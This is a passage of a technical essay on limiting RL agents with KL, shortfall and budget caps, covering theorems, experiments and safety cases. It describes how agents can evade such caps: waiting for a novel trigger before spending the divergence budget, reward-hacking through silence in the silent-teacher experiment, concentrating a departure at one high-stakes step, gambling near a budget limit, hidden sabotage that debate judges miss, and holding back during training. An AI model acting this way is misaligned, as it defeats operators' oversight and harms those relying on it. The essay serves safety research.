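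Every hypothesis that fits the record well has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, such as the step counter reaching one million, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so they fit the record equally well. The variant's only disadvantage is the extra code it needs to recognise the event and find high-reward actions. If that code takes 20 bits, the variant has about a millionth of the original's weight.

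An agent that behaves like the twin after the event therefore uses at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, however long it continues. The total is limited because the predictor keeps learning from what it observes. Suppose the original hypothesis gives each of the agent's new actions a probability of 1%, while the twin gives it 100%. The first five actions use about 4.6, 4.6, 3.9, 0.7 and 0.01 nats. By then the twin has predicted the recent actions so much better that it dominates the prediction, and further actions use almost nothing. Measured against the original hypothesis alone, every action would use 4.6 nats, and 100 actions would use 460.

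The theorem says that, once a new event E has occurred, a policy exists that comes as close as desired to the maximum reward, at a KL cost below

(d + K(U) + K(E) + K(s)) × ln 2 nats.

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, U is the reward function, and s is a number that determines when the search for a good policy stops. The constant d accounts for the remaining code. The printed theorem divides by log 2, but its proof gives this version. The bound includes neither the length of the run nor the number of human actions in the record.

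More data helps only because simple events that have already occurred can no longer work as triggers. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, because some future step number always has a short description. If the reward doesn't depend on acting quickly, the agent can copy the predictor, using none of its budget, until such an event occurs and then use the whole budget.

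How much this matters in practice depends on the program lengths, for which the paper gives no figures. A budget of 20 nats covers only 29 bits, which is very little code for a search over policies. If the code took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. A per-step limit of 0.001 nats would allow that much after 693,000 steps, so the theorem is a much bigger concern for long deployments with per-step limits than for runs with a small total budget. Also, no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and the theorem shows only that a harmful policy fits within the budget, not that a particular agent would find it.

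### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on a real language model. Their baseline was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which Mistral had trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral also played the student. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

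The experiments first used the usual training method, which applies a fixed penalty for each nat of divergence. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The later experiments instead used a hard limit on total divergence over the episode, built into the agent's network. Three agents had a limit of 20 nats and four had a limit of 10, but one of the four was discarded because it had learned too little.

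With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, after which staying silent added little, as in the example with the twin. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent couldn't change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it used nearly all of the 10 nats moving in that direction.

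Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and trained the agents further with the same total KL budgets. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the allowance per token had halved, because more of the conversation came after the switch. They conclude that developers should think about total KL rather than KL per token.

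OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. When it compared the two agents, it rated the one with the smaller budget better in 82.3% of pairs.

A budget of 10 nats would let an agent always do something that the baseline does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. They infer, plausibly but without measuring it, that the agent was more than 10 nats away from the human data while within 10 nats of the baseline model.

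The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer a predictor into a simple pattern with a one-off departure from the baseline. It doesn't test whether near-optimal behaviour is simple in general. Silence happened to be both simple and rewarding under this reward. The evidence also comes from one base model in one artificial task, with another language model as the judge.

### A baseline that withholds probability

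The proposed remedy replaces the average over hypotheses with a minimum. The baseline gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in a plausible set gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The new baseline gives them 60%, 30% and 0%. The remaining 10% is the probability of asking a person to choose.

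If the trusted policy is among the plausible hypotheses, this baseline never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. An agent within 10 nats of the baseline is therefore also within 10 nats of the trusted policy. The baseline gives zero probability to anything people would never do, so no finite budget allows it. The method comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, whose imitator updates its weights only on actions the human chose. Unlike the silent teacher, their imitator therefore can't make a strange pattern look normal by repeating it.

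The remedy may leave no action within the budget, in which case the agent has to stop or ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer over time, but the limit in their proof can be very large. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses at least as likely, and α has to be well below the true hypothesis's starting weight. In the worst case, the limit grows with the fourth power of one divided by that starting weight.

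The paper's toy example had about half a million hypotheses about how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. With α at 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the formula would allow the imitator to ask for help at every step for about 10⁵⁰ steps. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times on average, and no client left. A client needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in roughly 4% of those. This is encouraging, but the true policy was guaranteed to be among the hypotheses, which developers can't guarantee for real people.

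Nobody yet knows how to build such a baseline for a large language model. The system would need to run every plausible hypothesis to find the minimum. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate this set of hypotheses. But where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this approach without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

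The remedy could also block useful actions. In replies to a LessWrong post about the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that it works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another would reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took intermediate steps no person would take. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and promise only decent superhuman performance without catastrophe. In a further reply, a commenter proposes checking whether behaviour looks normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. A conversation full of silence might fail the summary check, but nobody in the thread had tested the idea.

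Ebtekar and Cohen's later proposal, the golden handcuffs agent, falls back on a real mentor instead of a learned baseline. The agent has always received rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a large loss, so it predicts lower value in unfamiliar situations and hands control to the mentor. Under the safety theorem, a mentor is in control the first time any sufficiently simple event occurs, which addresses the trick of waiting for a new event. But under the schedule in the performance theorem, an agent that plans about 100 steps ahead would still leave the mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million. No computer can run this agent exactly either.

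### Which baselines and caps the result affects

The theorem doesn't apply to a hand-written baseline whose probabilities the operator knows exactly. But many hand-written rules always choose the same action in a given situation, so any departure has infinite KL divergence. To give the agent some freedom, the designer has to assign a little probability to other actions, and can leave the dangerous ones at zero. The theorem does apply to a human baseline, because a KL cap needs probabilities and only a predictor of the human can supply them.

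If people trust the learned model itself, rather than the humans it imitates, there is no imitation gap. The LessWrong proposal to use a model like GPT-4 as the baseline is an example. However, people usually trust a model because of behaviour they have observed, and a thousand test conversations would probably not include something the model does once in 22,000. An agent with a 10-nat cap could do that same thing every time.

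Density-ratio caps measured against a predictor have the same flaw, but they fail more gradually. A cap over the whole run limits the probability of a harmful switch to a fixed multiple of the predictor's probability for that switch. That limit is above zero even if people would never make the switch.

Another measure, total variation distance, is the total probability the agent moves from some outcomes to others. A cap of 1% lets the agent move 1% of its probability to the plan with the highest reward, even if the baseline would never choose that plan. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the baseline is the trusted policy itself.

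Caps on realised losses don't use action probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but the experiment still exposes two weaknesses. A shortfall cap based on the sentiment score would not have stopped the silent teacher, because silence raised the score. Returning control to the baseline would not have restored normal teaching either, because Mixtral, after reading several empty replies, gave a high probability to another. That high probability is also why silence added little to the measured departure from the baseline. An operator would have had to clear the transcript as well.

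### Whether training still uses the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, and repeated in the 2025 conference version, that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty toward a predictive base model. Published training methods now differ on whether to use this penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as typical when a model learns from human preferences. For tasks with answers that a program can check, *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the penalty in its objective, as does the theoretical analysis in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026).

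Other training methods drop the penalty for departing from the baseline. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets it to zero and cites other recent methods that do the same. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the standard objective as reward alone, with no penalty. These papers are weak evidence of how the largest companies train their models, but they are reason enough not to assume that a model has been held close to a known baseline.

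Many methods limit each update instead of the total departure from a trusted baseline. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the new policy moves from the one that generated the latest training data. It recommends capping total variation or KL instead of probability ratios. The usual ratio limit blocks a rise in probability from 0.001% to 0.1% but may allow a fall from 99% to 80%. Replacing it makes sense for stable training, the paper's main purpose, but for a safety cap, the hundredfold rise in a rare action may be more worrying.

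Small updates may make strange strategies less likely, since training mostly strengthens actions that the model already tries and that have earned reward. But they don't cap the total departure from the baseline. KL behaves like a squared distance, so 100 updates of 0.001 nats in the same direction can add up to about 10 nats. A moving reference has a similar weakness because it can drift along with the model. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025), for example, keeps the KL penalty but allows the reference to be a moving average of the model's own recent versions.

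Even a fixed baseline may restrict a model's wording more than its plans. Gibberish adds to the total departure at every token, whereas a fluent argument for exploiting a flaw in the reward may need only a few unlikely choices, after which the baseline model would continue in much the same way.

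## Counterexamples: irreversible steps and agents that adapt to the limit

A cap on total departure protects people only if no single action can do most of the damage and the cap still works when the agent plans with it in mind. Either assumption can fail, even if the operator knows the baseline's behaviour exactly.

### Deployments where no single decision matters much

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a *low-stakes setting* as a deployment in which a few decisions cannot do serious harm. In such a setting, the operator cares only about average behaviour over long periods. If the agent starts to perform badly, perhaps because its tasks have changed, the operator collects new examples and retrains it before the losses add up.

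The formal definition uses two quantities. The most that any one decision can cost, compared with another choice, is ρ. The delay before retraining takes a decision into account, counted in further decisions, is k. The agent can therefore do at most about ρk of damage before retraining responds. The goal is that over T decisions the agent falls short of a well-behaved agent of equal ability by no more than an amount proportional to

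ρk√T.

This also limits total shortfall, but it compares the agent with an ideal one instead of an existing baseline, and retraining replaces the fallback. Suppose one decision can cost at most $10 and the delay is 100 decisions. Leaving out the constant factor, the limit is $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The average shortfall shrinks because √T grows more slowly than T. The standard proofs of such limits cover only models with a simple (convex) loss function, so it is reasonable to hope the limit holds for neural networks, but these proofs don't guarantee it.

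A low-stakes deployment can still do harm. Thousands of small decisions can slowly ruin a company if nobody can tell that they are bad, because retraining corrects only the errors that someone recognises. Retraining must also remain possible, so an action that disables retraining or the fallback is high-stakes even if it does no immediate harm.

### From an error rate to a limit on total harm

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, and the operators then reset the data centre. The paper's main concern is sabotage, such as faked results.

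Developers train the agent through debate. Two copies of the model argue over whether an answer or action is right, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to debate nearly as well as it can.
2. A model that debates this well makes errors in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Debate and retraining continue during deployment, which keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
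4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause such an outcome. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and ε is one in 10,000, so the agent averages one bad action per run. If bad actions are independent, the probability of at least five in one run is 0.37%, and the probability of at least ten is about one in 9 million. But if a single bad action is enough, the relevant figure is the probability of at least one, which is 63%.

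Errors may not be independent, however. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, as if a skilled adversary had chosen it. Over 1,000 runs, an average error rate of one in 10,000 allows 1,000 errors, enough for five in each of 200 runs. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within every run. The runs must also be unable to build on one another, which is why the data centre is reset.

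For losses that vary in size, Buhl and colleagues suggest a limit on the total proportional to

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term is Christiano's and covers the time the agent takes to adapt. The second covers errors that remain after training succeeds, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If ε′ is one in 10,000 and k is 1, the terms are 1,000ρ and 100ρ after a million decisions. They are equal after 100 million decisions, and beyond that the second is larger.

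The safety case is a research plan, and Buhl and colleagues say it is not strong with current techniques. For example, nobody knows how to make sure that the model has not held back during training to keep some of its behaviour from being changed.

### When one error is enough

An agent with an error rate of one in 10,000 makes about 100 errors in a million actions. If each error costs at most $10, the total is at most about $1,000. If one error destroys a hospital's only copy of its patient records, the other 99 hardly matter. The error rate is the same in both cases, so an operator cannot judge from it alone whether the deployment is tolerable.

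Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings. The fourth claim fails by definition, because in these settings a few bad actions are enough to cause a catastrophe. The third also fails, because retraining after a fatal error comes too late. A fallback that responds to recorded losses also acts too late.

A low enough rate of fatal errors would solve the problem, but demonstrating such a rate is very hard. To keep the probability of a fatal error below 1% over a million actions, an agent must make fewer than about one fatal error per 100 million actions. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an operator would need about 300 million test actions without a fatal error, in conditions that resemble the deployment.

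Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions for each step and checking them before the agent carries any out. They expect this to reduce the loss and perhaps repair the third claim, but not to repair the fourth completely.

### Asking an adviser before an irreversible step

Another approach is to let a trustworthy adviser, such as a human operator, take the steps that might be irreversible. In Vanessa Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, a mathematical version of this idea, the agent can either act at each step or let the adviser act in its place.

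The agent starts with a list of worlds it might be in and a probability for each. At regular intervals it picks a world at random according to these probabilities and follows the best plan for that world. If the plan calls for an action that might be unsafe, the agent lets the adviser take that step and learns from what the adviser does. It drops worlds that have become very improbable and worlds whose plans included actions it judged unsafe.

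The original theorem requires two things of the adviser. First, the adviser never takes an action that loses value in the long run, so the agent can safely copy whatever the adviser does in the same situation. Second, the adviser takes the best action with at least some minimum probability, so the agent eventually sees it. If that minimum is 1%, the agent may need 100 delegations on average to see the best action in a given situation.

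These demands are too strict when a catastrophe is already approaching. Every delay then loses value, so only an adviser who knew the best response could meet the demands. A later version of the theorem distinguishes dangerous states, in which a catastrophe is approaching, from safe ones. The adviser may make a mistake with a small probability at each step in a dangerous state, but must still avoid every lasting loss in a safe one.

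An example accompanying the later theorem shows how such an agent can do better than its adviser. Suppose only the right 30-digit binary code can prevent a catastrophe. Each step adds or deletes a digit or, once all 30 are in place, submits the code. Submitting a wrong code causes the catastrophe, and each step of delay has a one in 24 million chance of causing it. The adviser recognises the right code on seeing it and almost never submits a wrong one, but otherwise types at random. There are about a billion possible codes, so the catastrophe will almost certainly happen before the adviser finds the right one. The agent starts with a short list of candidate codes. It can type one in 30 steps, with a risk of about one in 810,000 that the delay causes the catastrophe, and then let the adviser decide whether to submit it.

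The agent succeeds only if the right code is on its list, just as the theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's candidates. The proven limit on the agent's risk is also very loose. For a code of n digits, the limit is n^(−1/4) times an unspecified constant. The factor n^(−1/4) is 0.43 for 30 digits and falls to 0.1 only at 10,000 digits.

The main obstacle in practice is how reliable the adviser must be. The baseline for a shortfall cap only has to earn enough on average, while an adviser has to avoid lasting mistakes in every safe state the agent might bring about. If a human adviser made a permanent mistake in one of every 100,000 delegated steps, the chance of at least one such mistake in 10,000 delegated steps would be 9.5%. Delegation makes the adviser responsible for avoiding irreversible harm, so it helps only if the adviser is much better than the agent at recognising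 that harm.

### Why an agent near its limit may gamble

An agent that knows about a cap may change its behaviour as the slack runs out. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an ideal planner whose budget rises with every gain and falls with every loss. If the budget reaches zero, the planner has to stop and earns nothing more. Their model has no baseline, but a shortfall cap is similar if the agent earns nothing after the fallback, with slack taking the place of the budget.

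The agent maximises its total reward over a fixed number of steps, but no loss can reduce that total by more than the agent's remaining budget. With 10 left, it weighs a loss of 10 and a loss of 1,000 equally. Similarly, the owners of a limited company can lose no more than they invested.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant chooses among three kinds of answer, and the budget is the user's remaining patience:

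- Asking for more detail always earns 1.
- A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 90% and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7.
- An extreme answer earns 10 with probability 95% and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

The table shows what each answer is worth to the agent when only one round remains.

| Budget left | Ask for detail | Moderate answer | Extreme answer |
|---|---|---|---|
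| 1 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 1 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |

The agent prefers the extreme answer when the budget is below 50. An operator who bears the whole loss would prefer the moderate answer at every budget, because that answer has the higher true average.

By the general theorem, an agent with a small enough budget near the end of its run chooses the action with the greatest upside, meaning the highest average when losses count as zero. With few steps left, the agent has little future reward to lose by being stopped, and with a small budget, most of a large loss doesn't count. At the last step, the theorem applies whenever the advantage in upside is at least the remaining budget. Here the upsides are 9.5 and 9, so the theorem guarantees the extreme answer only for budgets up to 0.5. The table shows that the agent can also gamble at much larger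 budgets.

A small budget has the opposite effect when many steps remain. The agent has so much future reward to protect that even a slightly better chance of survival can outweigh a higher immediate reward. With a large budget, the agent is risk-neutral and takes the action with the highest average reward. The proof covers budgets large enough to absorb the worst loss at every remaining step, which for the assistant means at least 10,000 with 100 rounds left.

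Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed the best policies for three simulated problems by working backward from the last step. In the assistant example, an agent with a low budget chooses the risky answer when few rounds remain and avoids it when many do, switching somewhere between 100 and 200. One successful risky answer adds 10 to the budget, which would otherwise take ten questions, so it saves nine rounds worth about 7 each later on. By a rough calculation, a 5% chance of losing all future rewards outweighs this saving only when at least about 170 rounds remain. In a second problem, with ten randomly generated actions, the best policy also took risks in short runs and avoided them in long ones.

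The third problem is a choice between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Someone who had to pay every loss would never choose the golden coin, because it earns nothing on average. But an agent that has $1, three rounds to play and no way to go below zero should start with the golden coin. Its best plan leaves it with $6.88 on average, compared with $4 if it chooses silver every time. If the operator has to pay the agent's debts, the same plan leaves the operator with $1.25 on average and ends in debt 62.5% of the time.

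Heavier penalties for bad outcomes do not help in this model, because the agent already ignores any loss beyond its budget. The operator can instead reward a safe alternative, provided it shares no possible outcomes with the risky action. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant would ask for more detail if the bonus for doing so were above 8. The operator can also have the agent plan further ahead, which makes survival more valuable.

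An operator can remove the incentive by counting the whole loss against the agent's reward, for instance in simulated training that keeps calculating reward after the cap is broken. A gate that compares the worst possible loss with the slack before each action also prevents this gamble. With a slack of 10, it would let the assistant only ask for more detail. The gate requires a known bound on the worst loss, and the gamble is most harmful where no such bound exists.

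The results concern a perfect planner that knows the probability of every outcome and has only one budget. They show that the incentive exists, but a trained agent may be unable to calculate the best plan or may not know how much of its budget is left.

### What it costs to avoid ruin

An agent that doesn't know the outcome probabilities has to learn them before its budget runs out. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies this in a bandit setting where each play of an arm earns 1, 0 or −1. The learner starts with a budget B, and play ends for good if the budget reaches zero, which is called ruin. In a medical trial, for example, an ethics committee might set B to limit the harm to patients.

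Suppose there are two arms and the starting budget B is 4. The steady arm wins in 10% of plays and loses in 2%, for an average gain of 0.08 per play. The bold arm wins in 60% and loses in 40%, for an average gain of 0.2. If a learner plays only one arm, the probability of ruin is that arm's loss rate divided by its win rate, all raised to the power B. The table compares four policies over a very long run.

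| Policy | Probability of ruin | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always play the steady arm | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| Always play the bold arm | 20% | 0.16 |
| Give each arm half the budget | 1.8% | at most 0.145 |
| Split the budget, then explore more as it grows | about 1.8% | about 0.196 |

A learner that splits the budget stops playing an arm once that arm has lost its share of 2. The learner is ruined only if both arms lose their shares, which has a probability of 4% × 44%, or 1.8%. Riou and colleagues prove that any learner with a lower risk of ruin than this one on some problems has a higher risk on others.

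Because of this caution, the bold arm loses its share in 44% of runs and the learner never plays it again, even though it is the better arm. Over a long run, the learner earns at least a quarter less reward than the policy in the last row. That policy starts with the same split but returns to abandoned arms once the budget is large. With the recommended setting and a run of a million steps, this first happens when the budget passes about 221.

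Riou and colleagues prove that for any policy, including their own, there is a set of arms on which another policy earns more, by an amount proportional to the length of the run. Their policy meets the weaker standard that no other policy does at least as well on every problem and better on some.

Unlike the conservative bandits of Wu and colleagues, this setting has no baseline that is certain to restore the budget. Riou and colleagues consider such a baseline unrealistic for most of their intended applications, including medical trials. A drawdown cap on an agent's lead also provides no guaranteed way to restore the budget, so a more cautious learner can make early lockouts rarer only by giving up some of its gains.

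### Spending the whole allowance at one step

A capable agent could also stay within a cap and still do serious harm by choosing where to depart from the baseline. This objection came up in an online discussion of gradual deployment, where one participant proposed gradually raising the KL divergence allowed between a new policy and one known to be safe. Another agreed that a gradual approach is safer than a sudden high-stakes deployment but was unsure that it would always be available. The second participant also argued that a KL budget works against an attacker who acts at random but not against one who optimises. Every safe policy may have an unsafe one nearby, because the danger can lie in a small part of the agent's behaviour.

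For example, suppose an agent has a budget of 1 nat for a run of 1,000 steps. At one step it can approve a fraudulent payment, which the baseline would do with probability 1%. If a fault spreads the full 1 nat of divergence evenly across the run, only 0.001 nats fall on that step. The probability of approval can then rise to at most 1.5%, and the fault may just as easily lower it. An agent that copies the baseline everywhere else and uses the full 1 nat at the payment step can raise the probability to 36%.

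Caps on losses have the same weakness. An agent with 100 units of slack may lose 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps or all 100 at once. If the lost units are money, the two are equally bad. But the single loss might come from deleting an archive that the reward function undervalues, and an agent looking for the most harm per unit of slack would choose that kind of target.

The UK AI Security Institute's debate safety case raises the same concern about rare failures. The agent might cause harm only where the judge cannot detect it, and these undetected errors could form a coordinated plan. The safety case offers some hope that judges are less likely to miss severe errors than minor ones, in which case the undetected errors would do little damage. This is plausible for a crude attack, but an optimising agent would look for severe errors that judges miss.

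Raising the stakes gradually is a good reply if the agent behaves the same way at every level. After 3,000 decisions without a serious error, an operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. If the largest possible loss per decision is $1,000, the expected loss is below $1 per decision. After 300,000 clean decisions, the same reasoning supports a largest loss of $100,000. But an agent that waited for high stakes before misbehaving would pass every earlier stage, so its clean record would be no evidence of how it would behave at the next. Some tasks also have no low-stakes version for building a record.

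Density-ratio caps limit concentrated departures from the baseline more directly. A cap of e (about 2.72) on the whole run would hold the probability of the fraudulent payment to at most 2.7%, no matter where in the run the agent departed from the baseline.

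## Experiments with learned agents under cumulative limits

To measure how far the worst runs exceed the average, Tetteh and Fleming tested simulated robots on four running tasks, where speeding adds to the cost, and five navigation tasks, where touching hazards adds to it. The budget was again 25 units per episode. They trained most algorithms three times on each task, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten. A policy counted as safe in the tail only if that average was at most 25.

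In their two main comparisons, 11 pairings of an algorithm with a task had an average cost within the budget. In five of these, the tail average was also within the budget in every training run. In another three, the tail average was within the budget overall but above it in at least one training run. The remaining three, all on navigation tasks, had tail averages above the budget. One was the CPO result described earlier, and in the other two the worst tenth of episodes averaged 76 and 204 units.

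The share of episodes within budget can also be misleading. In one navigation test with two hazards, a robot stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but its ten worst episodes averaged 116 units. The six episodes over budget must therefore have averaged at least 177 units, about seven times the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of training on two navigation tasks, in 38 runs. In one, the robot could see how much of its budget remained, and a penalty replaced its reward once the budget ran out. Another penalised actions according to the worst costs they might lead to. None brought the worst episodes within the budget. With larger penalties, the robots earned almost no reward, yet their worst episodes still averaged more than about 130 units.

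The running tasks were easier. An algorithm that penalises the predicted tail cost was safe in every training run on three of the four tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried a simpler change, giving an ordinary penalty method an internal budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25. This produced safe policies on both tasks they tested, although they trained only once at each setting. On one of these tasks, the safe policy earned 41% less reward than the tail-penalising algorithm.

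The difference seems to depend on how often a robot can do the task both safely and well. On one running task, all 200 test episodes stayed within budget and typically earned high rewards. On a button-pressing navigation task, only 7% of episodes stayed within budget. This is a correlation across a few tasks, and something else about navigation could explain it. But where safe and successful episodes are this rare, heavier penalties may remove most of the reward without removing the worst runs. An operator would then need a fallback that can already do the job safely.

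### How often an agent exceeds its budget, and by how much

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive a budget at deployment and adapt to it without further training of their networks. The agents improve only by using the record of their earlier episodes on the same task, which is known as in-context learning.

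To build such an agent, Kwon and colleagues recorded a teacher program exploring tasks under many different budgets. They then trained a network to predict the teacher's next action from the record so far and the remaining budget. This method is called Safe AD. Their own addition, A-Lag, also predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. It multiplies the action's probability by e^(−λĉ), where λ is a penalty rate, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. With λ = 1, an action with a predicted cost of 1 becomes about 37% as likely as before, relative to an action with no cost. The penalty rate starts at zero, rises after an episode that goes over budget, and falls after one that stays under.

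In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot incurs cost when it exceeds a hidden speed limit. Each deployment had ten episodes and a randomly chosen cost budget of 0 to 15 units per episode. HalfCheetah is a similar task with a two-legged robot. The table compares the methods and also shows A-Lag on Ant with its penalty switched off.

| Task and method | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes | Average excess over all episodes |
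|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | 6 | 2.17 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | 12 | 2.23 |
| Ant, A-Lag without the penalty | 21.0% | 7 | 1.56 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | 20 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | 13 | 1.99 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. On Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much each time, so the average excess was nearly the same. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag went over budget more often than Safe AD but by less each time.

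Which method is safer depends on how harm grows with the excess. If every breach has the same consequence regardless of size, such as the loss of an operating licence, A-Lag is safer on Ant. If harm is proportional to the excess, the two methods are about equally safe. If harm grows with the square of the excess and every breach is of average size, A-Lag does about twice as much harm. Comparing the methods therefore requires both the violation rate and the average excess.

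Switching on the penalty made breaches on Ant rarer but larger, lowering the violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4% and raising the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23. One possible reason is that A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next step, so it cannot penalise an action that leads to speeding later. The penalty rate also changes only between episodes, which is too late to shorten a breach already under way.

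Episodes in these tests continued after their budget ran out. If the baseline had taken over at that point, the violation rate would measure how often it did so. The amount over budget would depend on the largest cost of a single step and how well the baseline could slow a robot that was already running too fast.

Kwon and colleagues also trained both methods on records in which every episode began with the largest budget, then tested them at randomly chosen budgets. The effect was clearest in DarkRoom, a grid with a hidden goal and 50 hidden obstacles, where budgets ranged from 1 to 15. The violation rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for Safe AD and 9.7 points higher for A-Lag than with training on varied budgets, and both methods earned less reward. In the single-budget records, the remaining budget was small only after the teacher had hit obstacles, so the networks had no examples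 of episodes that began with a small budget.

Results elsewhere were mixed. On Ant, training on varied budgets lowered Safe AD's violation rate by 14 percentage points in one training run but raised it by 8 and 30 points in the other two. Training on varied budgets therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, and an operator who plans to change a cap after deployment would need to test the agent at the new setting.

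An imitator may also copy its teacher's violations. In the Ant records with varied budgets, the teacher went over budget in 7.3% of episodes with its stronger controller and 12.5% with its weaker one. The training data drew equally on both controllers.

### Language models that estimate their remaining budget

Budgets for language-model agents usually count tokens, money or steps. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models available in April 2026 could estimate how much more they would need to finish a task. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, fixing software bugs and managing a warehouse over 24 weeks.

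Each model first worked through a task without a budget constraint. Lin and colleagues then replayed the record and, after each turn, asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost. The model could instead answer that it could no longer finish the task. Using a replay separated skill at estimating from skill at the task and kept the tokens used for estimates out of the total.

On all four tasks, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On software bugs, the models' estimated ranges contained the true cost between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time. The highest rate on any task was 50.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task. Models that did the work well did not necessarily estimate well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fixed the most bugs, 71.9%, but its ranges contained the true cost only 30.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2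 Instant fixed 57.8% and had the best ranges.

The models were also late to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run at the first prediction of failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

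Training improved the yes-or-no judgement much more than the ranges. Before training, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B model was right 25.5% of the time about whether it would finish a puzzle. Training on examples raised this to about 90%. After further training with rewards, its ranges contained the true cost 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Little of this skill carried over to other tasks, where trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

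An agent's shortfall against a baseline is harder to estimate than its token use, because a program can count tokens exactly, while the shortfall also depends on what the baseline would have earned. A model that misjudges its own token use is therefore unlikely to forecast its shortfall well, although Lin and colleagues did not test this. If the same optimism applied, a gate that relied on the agent's own estimate of how much shortfall an action would add would approve too many actions. The late warnings are a further reason to start the fallback before the slack is nearly gone, especially if the baseline needs some of it to recover.

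### Rewards that teach an agent to stay within budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep to a budget, which is a different skill from estimating one. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Their main environment was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated apps. At every turn, the agent saw its total and remaining budget, counted in steps, tokens or calls to the apps.

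Telling the models their budget did not reliably keep them within it. With 36 steps allowed, the untrained models completed only 37% and 19% of tasks within budget. Under token budgets, the larger one stayed within its limit in fewer than half of the episodes. Training on task success alone helped, but compliance remained weak.

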